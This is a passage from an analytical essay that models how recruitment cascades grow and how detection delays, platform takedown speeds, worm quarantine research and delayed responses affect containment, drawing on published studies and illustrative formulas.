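Robbins also found a mathematical error. When conspirators died or left, Grimes's curves for the chance that the secret was already out eventually fell, which is impossible because a secret that is out stays out. The original formula multiplied the current leak rate by the total time elapsed instead of adding up the rate as it changed. Grimes fixed this in *Correction* (2016). He had estimated that, for a one-off event whose participants gradually die, the chance of exposure passes 5% at about 650 participants. He revised this to 1,328 participants for exposure within ten years. His main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

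Even after the correction, the formula has another weakness that matters for large cascades. It takes the expected number of leaks per year to be 1 − (1 − leak rate)^N, which can never exceed one however many people know the secret, so no conspiracy can reach a 95% chance of exposure in under three years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the same formula but counts in weeks, which raises the ceiling to one leak a week. The earlier paper calculates that a conspiracy of 714,000 drug-company employees would reach 95% in 3.17 years, while the later one calculates 45 weeks for about 887,000 employees. The extra employees account for only a small part of that difference. Multiplying the leak rate by N, as in the derivation above, avoids the problem.

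The later paper's model is closer to a recruitment cascade because the number of people who know the secret grows. With a constant 52,765 staff at public health bodies, the chance of exposure reaches 50% after 171 weeks. Adding researchers, whose numbers Grimes estimates from the growth in COVID-19 publications, reduces that to 50 weeks. The model still uses the leak rate from the original three scandals.

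If recruits were as discreet as these officials, their own leaks would expose a cascade far too late. Even the FBI laboratory's rate is about 1,500 times lower than a δ of 0.001 a day, and at that rate a cascade that doubled weekly would average nearly 150,000 members when a leak exposed it. Recruits are probably far less discreet, since they cannot recruit anyone without talking about the group, while many government employees have made secrecy part of their careers and risk prison if they break it.

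The scandals also suggest that the people most likely to speak up about a scheme may be those who are close to it but not taking part. Hagen reports an objection by the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who argues that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst took no part in the fraud he exposed at the FBI laboratory, and Peter Buxtun was a public health official who had learned about the Tuskegee experiment through his job. As Hagen notes, though, all three worked for or within the institutions concerned, so they were well placed to find out. People who refuse to join a cascade are in a similar position, because they know about the invitation and have no obligation to the group.

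### Reports that nobody understands

Hagen shows that earlier warnings had failed in two of Grimes's own cases, although Grimes assumes that one leak is enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward, with no more success. Hagen thinks that Edward Snowden succeeded in 2013 because he brought proof. In the Tuskegee case, Buxtun made repeated attempts before the story broke in 1972. Another group, which included the Public Health Service employee Bill Jenkins, sent an editorial about the experiment to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing came of it.

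These people knew a great deal about what they were reporting. Someone who has refused one invitation knows only that another person tried to get them to join something. A recruit who changes sides may know little more than who invited them and whom they invited. Neither can say whether recruits are bringing in further recruits. An officer who reads such a report has no reason to treat it differently from the many others about pushy salesmen and odd messages.

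Growth is visible only when someone compares reports over time. In the example with 20 recruits per report and weekly doubling, the second report would typically come about a week after the first, the third four days later, and the fourth three days after that. The shrinking gaps are the sign of a cascade, but chance could easily double or halve any one of them, so four reports are too few to establish the pattern. The reader would also have to realise that the reports concerned the same group, which is difficult if each recruiter uses a different name and pitch. An office that assesses every report separately, as Facebook did with the Stop the Steal groups, may never make the comparison.

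## What the delay before action costs

Between detection and action, a cascade grows by a factor of 2^(L/D), where L/D is the delay in doublings. Multiplying that by the mean size at detection gives the mean size when somebody acts:

size at action ≈ (1 + r/δ) × 2^(L/D)

The formula and the recruitment examples below are illustrations, not published results. With weekly doubling and δ at 0.001 a day, the cascade has about 100 members at detection. A 21-day delay allows three doublings, to about 800 members, and a 49-day delay allows seven, to about 12,800. A cascade that is unusually large at detection stays proportionally larger during the delay, so one in 20 exceeds 2,400 members after the 21-day delay.

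If the cascade doubles every day instead, it has about 690 members at detection, and the formula gives 1.5 billion after 21 days. After 49 days it gives tens of millions of times the world's population, but the cascade would run out of people willing to join long before then.

Suppose a million people are willing to join, and recruiting slows in proportion to the share already recruited. The daily-doubling cascade would then have recruited about 8% of this pool seven days after detection, 92% after 14 days and 99.9% after 21. Cutting the delay from 21 days to 14 reduces recruitment by only 8% of the pool, while cutting it from 14 to seven reduces it by 84% of the pool. Responders who are far too slow gain little from becoming somewhat faster, so they could wrongly conclude that speed doesn't matter.

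Even when people who refuse report a cascade early, it can keep growing during the delay before action. At the reporting rate assumed earlier, the mean number of recruits at the first signal was 17 with weekly doubling and 20 with daily doubling. After a 21-day delay, the cascade that doubles weekly would have about 140 members, and the one that doubles daily would have 44 million if enough people were willing.

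### Faster action, better detection or slower growth

The table shows the mean size at action for the weekly-doubling cascade, and what happens when one quantity changes.

| | 7-day delay | 21-day delay | 49-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 800 | 12,800 |
| Double the detection rate, δ | 100 | 400 | 6,500 |
| Halve the delay, L | 140 | 280 | 1,100 |
| Halve the growth rate, r | 70 | 140 | 570 |

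Doubling δ roughly halves the size at action however long the delay is, which has the same effect as acting one doubling time sooner, or a week in this example. Halving the delay reduces the size more than that only if the delay is longer than two doubling times. A team that already acts within a week therefore gains more from looking for earlier signals, while one that takes months gains more from acting faster.

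Halving the growth rate has as much effect as the other two changes combined, because the cascade is smaller at detection and doubles half as often during the delay. Responders can rarely slow the growth of a group they have not yet noticed, except through limits that apply to everyone.

### What the action has to achieve

To push R below 1, an action must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of the recruiting that would otherwise happen. That fraction is a third if R is 1.5 and two thirds if R is 3. If the action prevents only slightly more than this, the cascade will die out slowly. For example, if R falls only to 0.9, each recruit who has yet to start recruiting will lead to nine further members, on average.

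Removing members one at a time meets the condition only if responders find them early enough. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out the limit for diseases that health authorities fight by isolating people with symptoms. They let θ stand for the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear, or from people who never develop any. If isolation is a fraction ε effective, the reproduction number becomes

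R × (1 − ε + εθ)

The first part, 1 − ε, is the transmission from people isolation misses. The second, εθ, is the transmission from the others before they were isolated. With perfect isolation, the outbreak shrinks only if θ is below 1/R, that is, if each person infects fewer than one other before symptoms appear.

For a recruitment cascade, θ would be the share of a member's recruiting that happens before someone identifies and removes that member. If R is 3 and removal never misses anyone, θ must be below a third to stop the cascade. If removal misses one member in four, θ must be below a ninth. If R is 4 and removal misses one in four, the missed members alone bring in enough recruits to sustain the cascade, so no speed of removal is enough.

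When people recruit soon after joining, responders have very little time to act. In the European email campaign, half of those who forwarded the message did so within about four hours. If a cascade had R = 2 and the same timing, responders would have to remove every member within about four hours of joining to stop it from growing.

Fraser and colleagues estimated R and θ for four viruses. In SARS, less than 11% of transmission came before symptoms, and R was about 2 to 4 in Hong Kong, so effective isolation could control it without other measures. HIV probably had an R of no more than 5, but at least 80% of transmission came before AIDS symptoms. Fraser and colleagues concluded that isolation and contact tracing based on those symptoms would have done little in the early stages of the pandemic. A group whose members recruit quietly for months would pose the same difficulty, even if each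 recruited few people.

These are best cases, because the main analysis assumes that patients are isolated as soon as symptoms appear. Any delay increases θ. During the SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, the wait before patients went into hospital shortened over time but remained at two days or more.

Responders can make up some of the lost time by tracing the people a member has already recruited and stopping them before they recruit others. Fraser and colleagues found that contact tracing could reduce transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was more than 90% effective. Tracing helps less when isolation misses people, because responders can't trace the contacts of someone they haven't found. The study's equations left out this dependence and so overestimated the benefit of tracing, sometimes substantially, compared with a simulation that included it.

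Isolation and tracing require staff. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may contain an outbreak while cases are few but become infeasible once cases exceed the capacity to test or trace. Measures that cover the whole population, such as limits on large gatherings, depend less on the outbreak's size but place a larger burden on society because they apply to everyone.

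A delay can therefore rule out the response that needs fewer resources. Suppose that a team can remove 100 members a day and that none of them return. A cascade that doubles weekly grows about 10% a day, so the team can shrink it only while the cascade has fewer than about 1,000 members. After a 21-day delay, the average cascade has 800 members and gains about 80 a day, fewer than the team can remove. After 49 days, it gains nearly 1,300 a day, and removing 100 a day barely slows its growth.

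### Computer worms

Researchers have studied a similar race in detail with computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code-Red began infecting web servers by contacting random internet addresses. It infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. Most of their owners took 16 days to fix the flaw it exploited, so limiting the outbreak would have required blocking the worm's traffic before the machines were fixed.

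In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated how fast such a defence would need to be. They defined reaction time as the time needed to detect malicious activity, inform all participants and activate the defence. Unlike L, it therefore includes detection. In their simulation, 360,000 machines among about 4.3 billion addresses were vulnerable, and each infected machine tried ten addresses a second. They counted a defence as completely effective if, with 95% certainty, it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

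They compared blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from each machine known to be infected, with content filtering, which blocks any message that contains a pattern characteristic of the worm. When every machine on the internet took part, blacklisting needed a reaction time of less than 20 minutes, while content filtering could take up to two hours.

Blacklisting needs to be faster because identifying one infected machine does not help identify the next, so each new one can attack others until the defence identifies it too. At ten attempts a second, an infected machine finds a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes. Blocking the infected machine sooner than that keeps R below 1, the same condition that Fraser and colleagues derived for isolation.

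With content filtering, the delay occurs only once. The first infection reveals the pattern, and once the filter is in place, it stops every copy of the worm, including those on machines that nobody has identified. The simulated worm doubled about every 14 minutes, so in two hours it could double nearly nine times, growing about 400-fold from each machine it started on, and still reach less than 1% of its targets.

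Moore and colleagues appear to overstate the worm's spread when they say that, given unlimited time, it would infect every vulnerable machine if blacklisting took longer than 20 minutes. As the worm used up its targets, each infected machine would find fewer new ones before being blocked. For a 30-minute reaction time, the standard formula for the final size of an epidemic gives an infection rate of about 58% of vulnerable machines, so containment would still fail.

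The real Code-Red spread more slowly than the simulated one. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, put Code-Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, which would extend the deadline for blacklisting to about 53 minutes. But a worm's author can easily make it spread faster. To limit a worm that tried 100 addresses a second to 10% of its targets, blacklisting had to react within three minutes and content filtering within 18.

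In recruitment, the equivalent of blacklisting is to remove members' accounts one by one. The equivalent of content filtering is to block something recruiters share, such as an invitation link, a payment account or a script they copy. This can stop many unidentified recruiters, as long as they all depend on the blocked item. Moore and colleagues note that a worm could rewrite itself so often that each infected machine needed its own filter, in which case content filtering would work no better than blacklisting. Similarly, if recruiters each used their own words and links, blocking those would work no better than removing accounts one by one.

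Slammer, a worm released in January 2003, spread too fast for even a quick human response to contain. It infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* gives its initial doubling time as 8.5 seconds. Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour, but an hour is more than 400 times that doubling time. The filters relieved the congestion the worm was causing but did not limit its spread.

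Slammer was also unusually easy to filter because it had a distinctive signature and used a channel that carried little important traffic. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm*, if the worm had used the channel for ordinary web pages, filtering could have done more harm than the worm itself. Recruitment messages raise this problem more often, since blocking a group's slogan or link may also block journalists reporting on the group and relatives warning against it.

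### Gaps in coverage

The two-hour threshold assumes that everyone filters. Moore and colleagues also simulated the same two-hour reaction time with only some networks filtering. When 75% of customer networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still reached more than a quarter of its targets. When the 40 largest internet providers filtered all traffic passing through them, the worm reached less than 5%.

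The choice of participants mattered more than the number. The 100 largest providers did much better than half of all customer networks, a group of more than 5,000, because most traffic passes through a few large providers. If recruitment depends similarly on a few large platforms or payment companies, persuading those few to act may achieve more than persuading thousands of smaller ones.

Filtering by the 100 largest internet providers could not keep a worm making 100 attempts a second from reaching 18% of its targets, however quickly the providers reacted, because about 1% of the routes between vulnerable machines avoided their filters. A machine that would have infected another every two minutes without filters could still infect one about every three hours through those routes. Filtering does not clean infected machines, so each could keep trying indefinitely.

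Members do not keep recruiting at full speed forever, so a cascade can die out even if an action misses a few invitations. If each member would have recruited two others on average (R = 2), blocking 90% of invitations lowers R to 0.2. But if members move to a platform that doesn't block them, that platform will soon carry much more than 10% of the recruiting.

### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts how quickly each member can contact new people. It can apply to everyone from the start, so it needs no detection. Moore and colleagues describe a proposal to slow computer worms by limiting how often a machine may connect to unfamiliar machines. If every machine had such a limit, worms could spread up to ten times more slowly with little disruption to normal use, but their growth would still be exponential.

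If recruits send all the same invitations but later, generation time increases while R stays the same. A tenfold cut in the growth rate would turn weekly doubling into doubling every ten weeks. With δ still at 0.001, the mean size after a 49-day delay would fall from 12,800 to about 18. If the invitations themselves lead to detection, slower inviting would also produce fewer signals per day, and the mean would fall only to about 160. In either case, the cascade would eventually reach 12,800 if nobody used the extra time to stop it.

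Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues (2004), in *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, tested a way to use that time. They simulated 1,000 machines in 100 local networks, each with a gateway that limited outgoing connections and exchanged alerts with a group of other gateways. A gateway started filtering only after enough alerts had accumulated, so a single false alarm would not trigger it. Rate limits and shared alerts together slowed infection substantially more than either did alone.

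In their design, a worm that spreads slowly enough stays under the rate limit. It may also never trigger the filters, because the gateways' suspicion level gradually falls when alerts stop arriving. This weakness matters for recruitment because most inviters on Facebook also stayed well below its caps.

A lifetime limit on invitations works differently because it lowers R itself. If 2% of invitations succeed, a member needs to send 50, on average, to gain one recruit. Limiting every member to fewer than 50 would end the growth, as long as members could not open new accounts and recruiters did not become more selective about whom they invited.

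### How people differ from worms

People hesitate before joining, which gives responders more time. In the worm simulation, every attempt on a vulnerable machine succeeded, and the newly infected machine immediately began attacking others. A person may think about an invitation for days, ask a friend or want to hear from several members first. The thresholds of minutes and hours therefore do not apply to recruitment, although the reasons for them do.

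Unlike an infected machine, a member can also become disillusioned and stop recruiting, persuade others to leave and tell the authorities what the group is doing, which lowers R and raises δ. But someone whom a platform has removed can come back under another name, while a machine stays protected once its owner has repaired it.

Recruiters can change their message deliberately, perhaps within hours of finding that a link no longer works. A pattern block that would end a worm outbreak may therefore stop recruiters only until they rewrite the pitch. Diseases are only partly comparable, because viruses change through chance mutations. Thompson and colleagues describe how new variants can spread faster or evade immunity, as when the Alpha variant of the coronavirus led to a surge of cases in Britain and required stringent restrictions.

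Recruitment also differs from disease in how far people cooperate with control. Thompson and colleagues stress that outbreak control depends on people following public health measures, and that stigma can get in the way. People with SARS usually had good reason to seek treatment, which made them easier to find, whereas committed recruits have good reason to hide from anyone who might remove them. They may hide more carefully once they learn that someone is looking. If they do, δ falls and θ rises during the response, and an estimate that treats both as constant will be too optimistic.

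## How long platforms take to remove harmful content

Facebook usually removes a post after most of the people who would have reacted to it have already done so. Faster moderation would only partly help, because on most platforms much of the delay seems to come before anyone reports the post.

### Delays on five platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain each moderation decision in a public database, with the dates of posting and removal. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used these records to estimate how long illegal content stayed online in 2024. They included only cases in which the platform itself called the content illegal, and fitted a curve in which the share of posts still online after t days is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the mean delay.

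| Platform | Cases | Mean delay | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 4 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 21 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 60 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 94 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 198 days |

The medians are calculated from the fitted curve (τ × ln 2) and do not appear in the paper. Truong and colleagues consider their estimates optimistic because some posts stayed up much longer than the curve predicts.

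The ranking partly reflects the kinds of content each platform removes. Copyright violations, with a mean delay of 276 days, make up 92% of YouTube's cases. YouTube and TikTok are at opposite ends of the table, but their delays for hate speech were similar, at 12 and 10 days. Child endangerment content took 88 days to remove on YouTube and one day on TikTok. TikTok took a mean of eight days to remove terrorist content but 54 to remove fraud, perhaps because scams look more like legitimate content than terrorist material does.

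These records leave out illegal posts that nobody ever found, so they can't be used to measure how much a platform misses. They also cover an unusual part of moderation, since platforms attribute more than 99% of their decisions to their own terms of service rather than the law. The platforms write the records themselves. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, checked 353 million records from the database's first 100 days and found many inconsistencies, most of all in those from X, formerly Twitter. Truong and colleagues left X out because its data looked suspicious.

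Researchers simulated a network of 10,006 accounts, with follower links taken from Twitter, to find out how removal delays affect the spread of a post. At each step, an account could post something new, reshare something from its feed or do nothing. One post in 100 was illegal. Every illegal post had the same chance of being removed at each step, and the researchers set that chance to produce the mean delay they wanted to test.

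When the mean delay before removal was below about nine hours, removal prevented at least about 95% of the spread on every measure. With a mean delay of one day, it reduced both the number of people reached and the number of times they saw illegal posts by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, as was the case for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, removal made almost no difference to the amount of illegal content in people's feeds.

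These thresholds depend on how fast posts spread in the simulation, where illegal posts are no more appealing than legal ones and people see only what the accounts they follow have shared. Real platforms also recommend posts from strangers, which may leave moderators less time to act.

### What removals on Facebook prevented

Two studies of real Facebook posts found that removal prevented much less than the simulation suggests. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) followed the pages of 2,551 American news publishers around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They counted likes and other reactions, shares and comments as engagement. They estimated how much more engagement a removed post would have attracted from how engagement grew on surviving posts from the same page.

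Posts collected 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. In the three weeks before 4 January, 3,843 posts disappeared, half of them within about 21 hours of being posted. Their disappearance prevented only 21.2% of the engagement the researchers predicted for them.

On 11 January, Facebook announced that it would remove content containing the phrase "Stop the Steal". Over the next four days, 2,300 posts disappeared, nearly half of them more than 30 hours old. Removals rose from 183 to 575 a day, but that increase overstates the effect on engagement, because removing the older posts prevented only 0.60% of their predicted engagement.

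In the earlier period, 61 viral posts accounted for 44.8% of all engagement with removed posts, yet they stayed up slightly longer than other removed posts. In the hour before its typical removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 engagements, compared with 7.5 for an ordinary post. Platforms could therefore prevent much more engagement with harmful posts, without adding staff, by having moderators review the fastest-growing posts first.

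The researchers checked each post only once a day, which could bias the results in either direction. A post may have stayed online for up to a day after they last saw it, in which case its removal prevented less than they estimated. But they may never have seen posts that Facebook removed within a few hours, and those would have been its most effective removals. They also couldn't see who had removed a post, though the pattern across publishers convinced them it was nearly always Facebook.

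A study that checked posts more often found a similar result. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) estimated that removals prevented 24 to 30% of predicted engagement on Facebook posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The team checked 2.6 million posts every two or six hours in the summer of 2023, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025). Posts took a median of three hours to collect half their engagement. Most of the posts Facebook removed were some kind of spam, so the study may be a poor guide to how Facebook treats extremist recruiters.

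The three-hour figure casts doubt on the simulation's nine-hour threshold, at least for Facebook. If removal takes nine hours on average and follows the fitted curve, 72% of posts are still up after three hours. For posts that collect half their engagement within three hours, at least 36% of total engagement would occur before removal, compared with 5% or less in the simulation.

Goldstein and colleagues' median of 21 hours and the 21 days implied by the DSA records cover different content. The first is for news publishers' posts removed for any reason, and the second is for posts that Facebook called illegal. Goldstein and colleagues' American study also followed posts for only a few weeks, so it could not have recorded delays of several months.

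### Posts that prompt more posts

Removing a post also prevents the posts it would have prompted, and the posts those would have prompted in turn. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, include this effect by using a self-exciting process, a model in which every post temporarily raises the rate at which new ones appear. Let n be the average number of harmful posts that one harmful post directly prompts, which is the equivalent of R. If n is below 1, each post leads to 1/(1 − n) posts in total, counting itself. If removal lowers n to m, the share of harmful posts avoided is

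(n − m) / (1 − m)

Suppose a platform removes posts so late that it prevents only a tenth of the posts each would have directly prompted. If each post would otherwise prompt an average of 0.9 others (n = 0.9), the total started by one post, including the original, falls from 10 to about 5.3, a reduction of 47%. If n is 0.44, the reduction is only 7%. Late removal therefore reduces the total by a larger percentage when content is more contagious, because each prevented post would have led to more posts.

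Whether a removal comes too late depends on the content's half-life, the time a post takes to prompt half of its direct successors. Schneider and Rizoiu cite half-lives of 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. A one-day delay is therefore 60 half-lives on Twitter but about a ninth of one on YouTube. Measured in half-lives, YouTube's mean delay of 286 days (about 33 half-lives) is shorter than Facebook's 31 days (about 425). Truong and colleagues used the same Twitter-based network for every platform, so they may have judged YouTube too harshly, although removal after 33 half-lives is still very late.

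Schneider and Rizoiu fitted their model to tweets from the second half of 2022. For tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, n was typically 0.75 and the half-life about seven minutes, and removing harmful tweets after 24 hours would have prevented 29% of them. For #americafirst, n was typically 0.44 and the half-life 14 minutes, and removal after 24 hours would have prevented 13%.

Removing content after a day can still help, even though the half-life is seven minutes, because the fitted curve has a long tail. By its formula, about 14% of the direct successors of a #climatescam tweet arrive after the first day, whereas practically none would if the curve faded exponentially. The results assume that someone finds every harmful successor and removes it 24 hours after it appears, which is much more than any of these platforms seems to manage.

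In a recruitment cascade, removal has to bring R below 1. Imagine that all recruiting happened through Facebook posts and that Facebook removed every one of them at the speed Edelson and colleagues observed. If recruits arrived in step with engagement, removal would prevent 24 to 30% of recruiting, which would end the cascade only if R had been below about 1.3 to 1.4. (This is an illustration, not a published result.)

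### The time before anyone reports a post

Platforms seem to act quickly once somebody notifies them of a post. Truong and colleagues cite the platforms' own reports for 2024, most of which gave a median of less than 24 hours between notification and action. The median time from posting to removal was about four days on TikTok and 21 days on Facebook, so most of the delay probably came before notification.

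The comparison is imperfect because the platforms' reports do not separate illegal content from other violations, and outsiders cannot check them. A median also does not show how long the slowest cases take. The DSA database could settle the question if it recorded when each platform learned of a post, as Truong and colleagues recommend. If the platforms' reports are accurate, the response delay, L, is already short for most posts, and earlier detection would save more time than faster review.

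Legal deadlines start only when a platform learns of the content, so they do little to shorten the delay before then. The strictest, in a 2021 EU regulation, gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an order from a national authority. Germany's Network Enforcement Act allowed 24 hours for obviously illegal content and seven days for other illegal content, and Austria had a similar law. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced the German and Austrian limits with a duty to act "expeditiously" and sets no fixed deadline, although Schneider and Rizoiu describe 24 hours as the EU's current limit. In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid report to remove intimate images published without consent.

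Deadlines and penalties can still matter when a platform is slow to act on a report. The University of Michigan School of Information describes an audit in which researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X. The platform removed images far more quickly when the researchers reported them under copyright law than when they used its own policy on non-consensual nudity, so it evidently could have acted faster under that policy.

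### The risk of removing too much

Faster removal gives moderators less time to find out what a post means. *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* notes that moderators often work quickly and without enough context. Automatic filters are faster than moderators, but even a small error rate causes many wrongful removals when illegal posts are rare. For example, if one post in a thousand is illegal, a filter that catches every illegal post but also flags 1% of legal posts would remove about ten legal posts for every illegal one.

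Some of the posts that platforms restrict may be useful to the people the rules are meant to protect. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* describes how platforms restrict advice on reducing the harm from drug use, and warns that moderating discussion of self-harm may cut people off from support.

Fines for missing a deadline could lead platforms to remove more lawful posts, since a platform that is unsure whether a post is illegal can avoid the fine by removing it. France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with a 24-hour deadline in 2020, partly because platforms would have had to decide what was illegal without waiting for a judge.

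It is hard to establish how often platforms remove legal content by mistake. Truong and colleagues cite a study by the Future of Free Speech project of comments that vanished from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments were legal, depending on the country and platform. These percentages are not error rates, because some users deleted their own comments and platforms' rules forbid many things that the law allows.

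Truong and colleagues conclude that platforms should immediately remove only obvious cases. For the rest, they suggest showing the post to fewer people until a reviewer has decided. This would also suit a recruitment cascade, because slowing recruitment would reduce the harm done during a careful review. Mistakes would be easier to reverse, though restoring a post the next day would do little good if it announced a meeting for that night.

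### Why removing posts may not stop a network

A network can keep operating after a platform removes its posts. If a group publishes one invitation a day and the platform removes each one after 21 hours, people can see an invitation seven-eighths of the time, and the group loses no members. In January 2021, all the posts that Facebook removed after more than 30 hours came from pages that had already lost posts, so the earlier removals had not stopped those pages from breaking the rules. Facebook also removed 12 entire pages, which stopped them from publishing more under the same name.

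Removing accounts may also achieve less than it appears to. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) simulated bans on the leading spreaders of unreliable content, using a model fitted to Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers usually estimate a ban's effect by deleting the banned users' activity from past data and measuring how much unreliable content remains. When the team instead banned users during the simulation, the remaining users reshared more, and unreliable content fell by less than the usual method predicts. This happened only with methods that were good at choosing whom to ban. The study covers sharing, not recruitment, but recruiters might also do more when others are removed.

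The DSA records cannot show how long a network lasts because they do not link decisions to accounts. A hundred removed posts could come from a hundred unrelated people or one persistent group. The Facebook studies cover only public posts, so they miss closed groups and private messages, where recruiters may do much of their persuading. Engagement is also a poor measure of recruitment because a person may like a post within minutes and never join, or may think about it for a week before joining.

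A removal time of 21 hours is too slow for a post that gathers half its engagement in three hours, but it is only an eighth of the doubling time of a cascade that doubles weekly. If platforms could remove whole networks as quickly as they remove news publishers' posts, most cascades would barely grow during the delay. But recognising a network takes much longer, and Facebook needed about nine weeks to recognise Stop the Steal.

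## Warnings, press exposure and backlash

A moderation team of fixed size falls behind a growing cascade, but public warnings, news stories and opposition can grow with it. Whether this reaction ends the cascade depends on how steeply it strengthens and how late it comes. Publicity can also bring in recruits.

### Responses that strengthen with size

Suppose that a cascade with N members grows at rate r, while the response removes members, or prevents the recruiting of new ones, at a rate that also depends on N:

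dN/dt = rN − cN^(1+γ)

Here c sets the strength of the response, and γ sets how steeply the response per member rises with size. (The equation is applied here for illustration, and the calculations in this section are not published results unless a source is named.)

If γ is zero, the response removes the same fraction of members each day whatever the cascade's size, and it stops the cascade only if c exceeds r. A cascade that doubles weekly grows by about 10% a day. Removing 9% of its members a day would only stretch the doubling time to about 11 weeks.

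If γ is above zero, the response per member eventually catches up with growth, at the size

N* = (r/c)^(1/γ)

The cascade grows below this size and shrinks above it, so N* is a ceiling. Any γ above zero produces one, but it may be too high to matter. If a cascade grows by 10% a day and the response removes 1% of members a day when there are 100 of them, the removal rate has to rise tenfold to stop the growth. That happens at 1,000 members if γ is 1, at 10,000 if γ is 0.5, and at a million if γ is 0.25. If γ is 0.1, the ceiling is a trillion members, more than 100 times the world's population.

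The team in the earlier example, which could remove only 100 members a day, has a γ of −1 and so sets no ceiling.

Social proof can make growth faster than exponential, which changes the first term:

dN/dt = aN^(1+ε) − cN^(1+γ)

In a large enough cascade, the term with the larger exponent exceeds the other. In the earlier example, a group of 100 members grows by 5.8% a day, with ε = 0.1. If the response removes 2.9% of members a day at that size and γ is 0.2, growth stops at about 100,000 members. If the response instead removes a constant 8% of members a day (γ = 0), the group shrinks if it has fewer than about 2,500 members and grows if it has more. A response that would have been strong enough in the first month can therefore fail later even if it has not weakened. When the two exponents are equal, the outcome depends on whether a or c is larger.

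Nobody seems to have measured γ for recruitment. It is probably well above zero for press attention, since a group of ten is rarely news, and close to zero for a routine warning that a bank shows every customer.

### Reacting to old information

These equations assume that responders react to the cascade's current size. In practice they react to reports and statistics that are days or weeks old. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed an equation for populations that includes such a delay:

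dN/dt = rN(t)(1 − N(t − τ)/K)

The strength of the response today depends on the number of members τ days ago. Setting the delay τ to 0 gives the equation above with γ = 1 and K = r/c.

Near the ceiling K, the gap between N and K changes at −r times what the gap was τ days earlier. A gap that closes smoothly would shrink in proportion to e^(−xt/τ) for some positive x, and substituting this gives

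rτ = x e^(−x)

The right-hand side is never larger than 1/e, so a smooth approach is possible only if rτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. With longer delays, the cascade swings above and below K. The swings die away if rτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. Above that limit they continue indefinitely, and close to it each full swing takes about four times the delay.

These limits correspond to delays of about 0.53 and 2.3 doublings. E. M. Wright conjectured in 1955 that the population settles at K from any starting size as long as rτ does not exceed the upper limit, π/2. Wright also proved that lasting oscillations exist above that value. *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) completed the proof of the conjecture, and *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian* (2025) reviews the partial results in between.

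The table shows how far a cascade that starts small and doubles weekly would overshoot, calculated from Hutchinson's equation.

| Delay | Delay in doublings | First peak, as a multiple of K |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.7 days | Up to 0.53 | 1 (no overshoot) |
| 7 days | 1 | 1.07 |
| 16 days | 2.3 | 2 |
| 21 days | 3 | 3.2 |
| 49 days | 7 | 47 |

With a 21-day delay and a ceiling of 1,000, the group reaches about 3,200 members before it starts to shrink. Responders keep reacting to the old, high numbers and drive it well below 1,000. As reports fall, they ease off, and the group grows back. An agency that opens a task force when complaints peak and closes it when they fall could produce this cycle by itself. With a 49-day delay, the first crash would take the group far below one member, so a real group would grow enormously once and then disappear.

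*Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019) explains that biological modellers have criticised Hutchinson's equation because it has no clearly defined terms for births and deaths and includes a delay mainly to reproduce observed behaviour. Robert May fitted the equation to data on fluctuating laboratory blowfly populations. But an alternative equation, which also has a delay, does not produce the stable cycles that Hutchinson's does. Predicting cycles of recruitment therefore requires knowing what responders do when numbers fall. If a platform keeps its ban in place, or people remember a scandal for years, the group may never grow back. Overshoot is a safer prediction because it requires only that the response lag behind growth.

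### Warnings that people pass on

Warnings can spread from person to person, as invitations do. In 2009 Sebastian Funk and colleagues modelled an epidemic in which people who hear about the disease take precautions and tell others, although the information gets less reliable each time someone repeats it. Awareness made the outbreak smaller but could not prevent it when everyone mixed at random. If people reacted to cases close to them, awareness could stop the disease, provided the disease was not too infectious.

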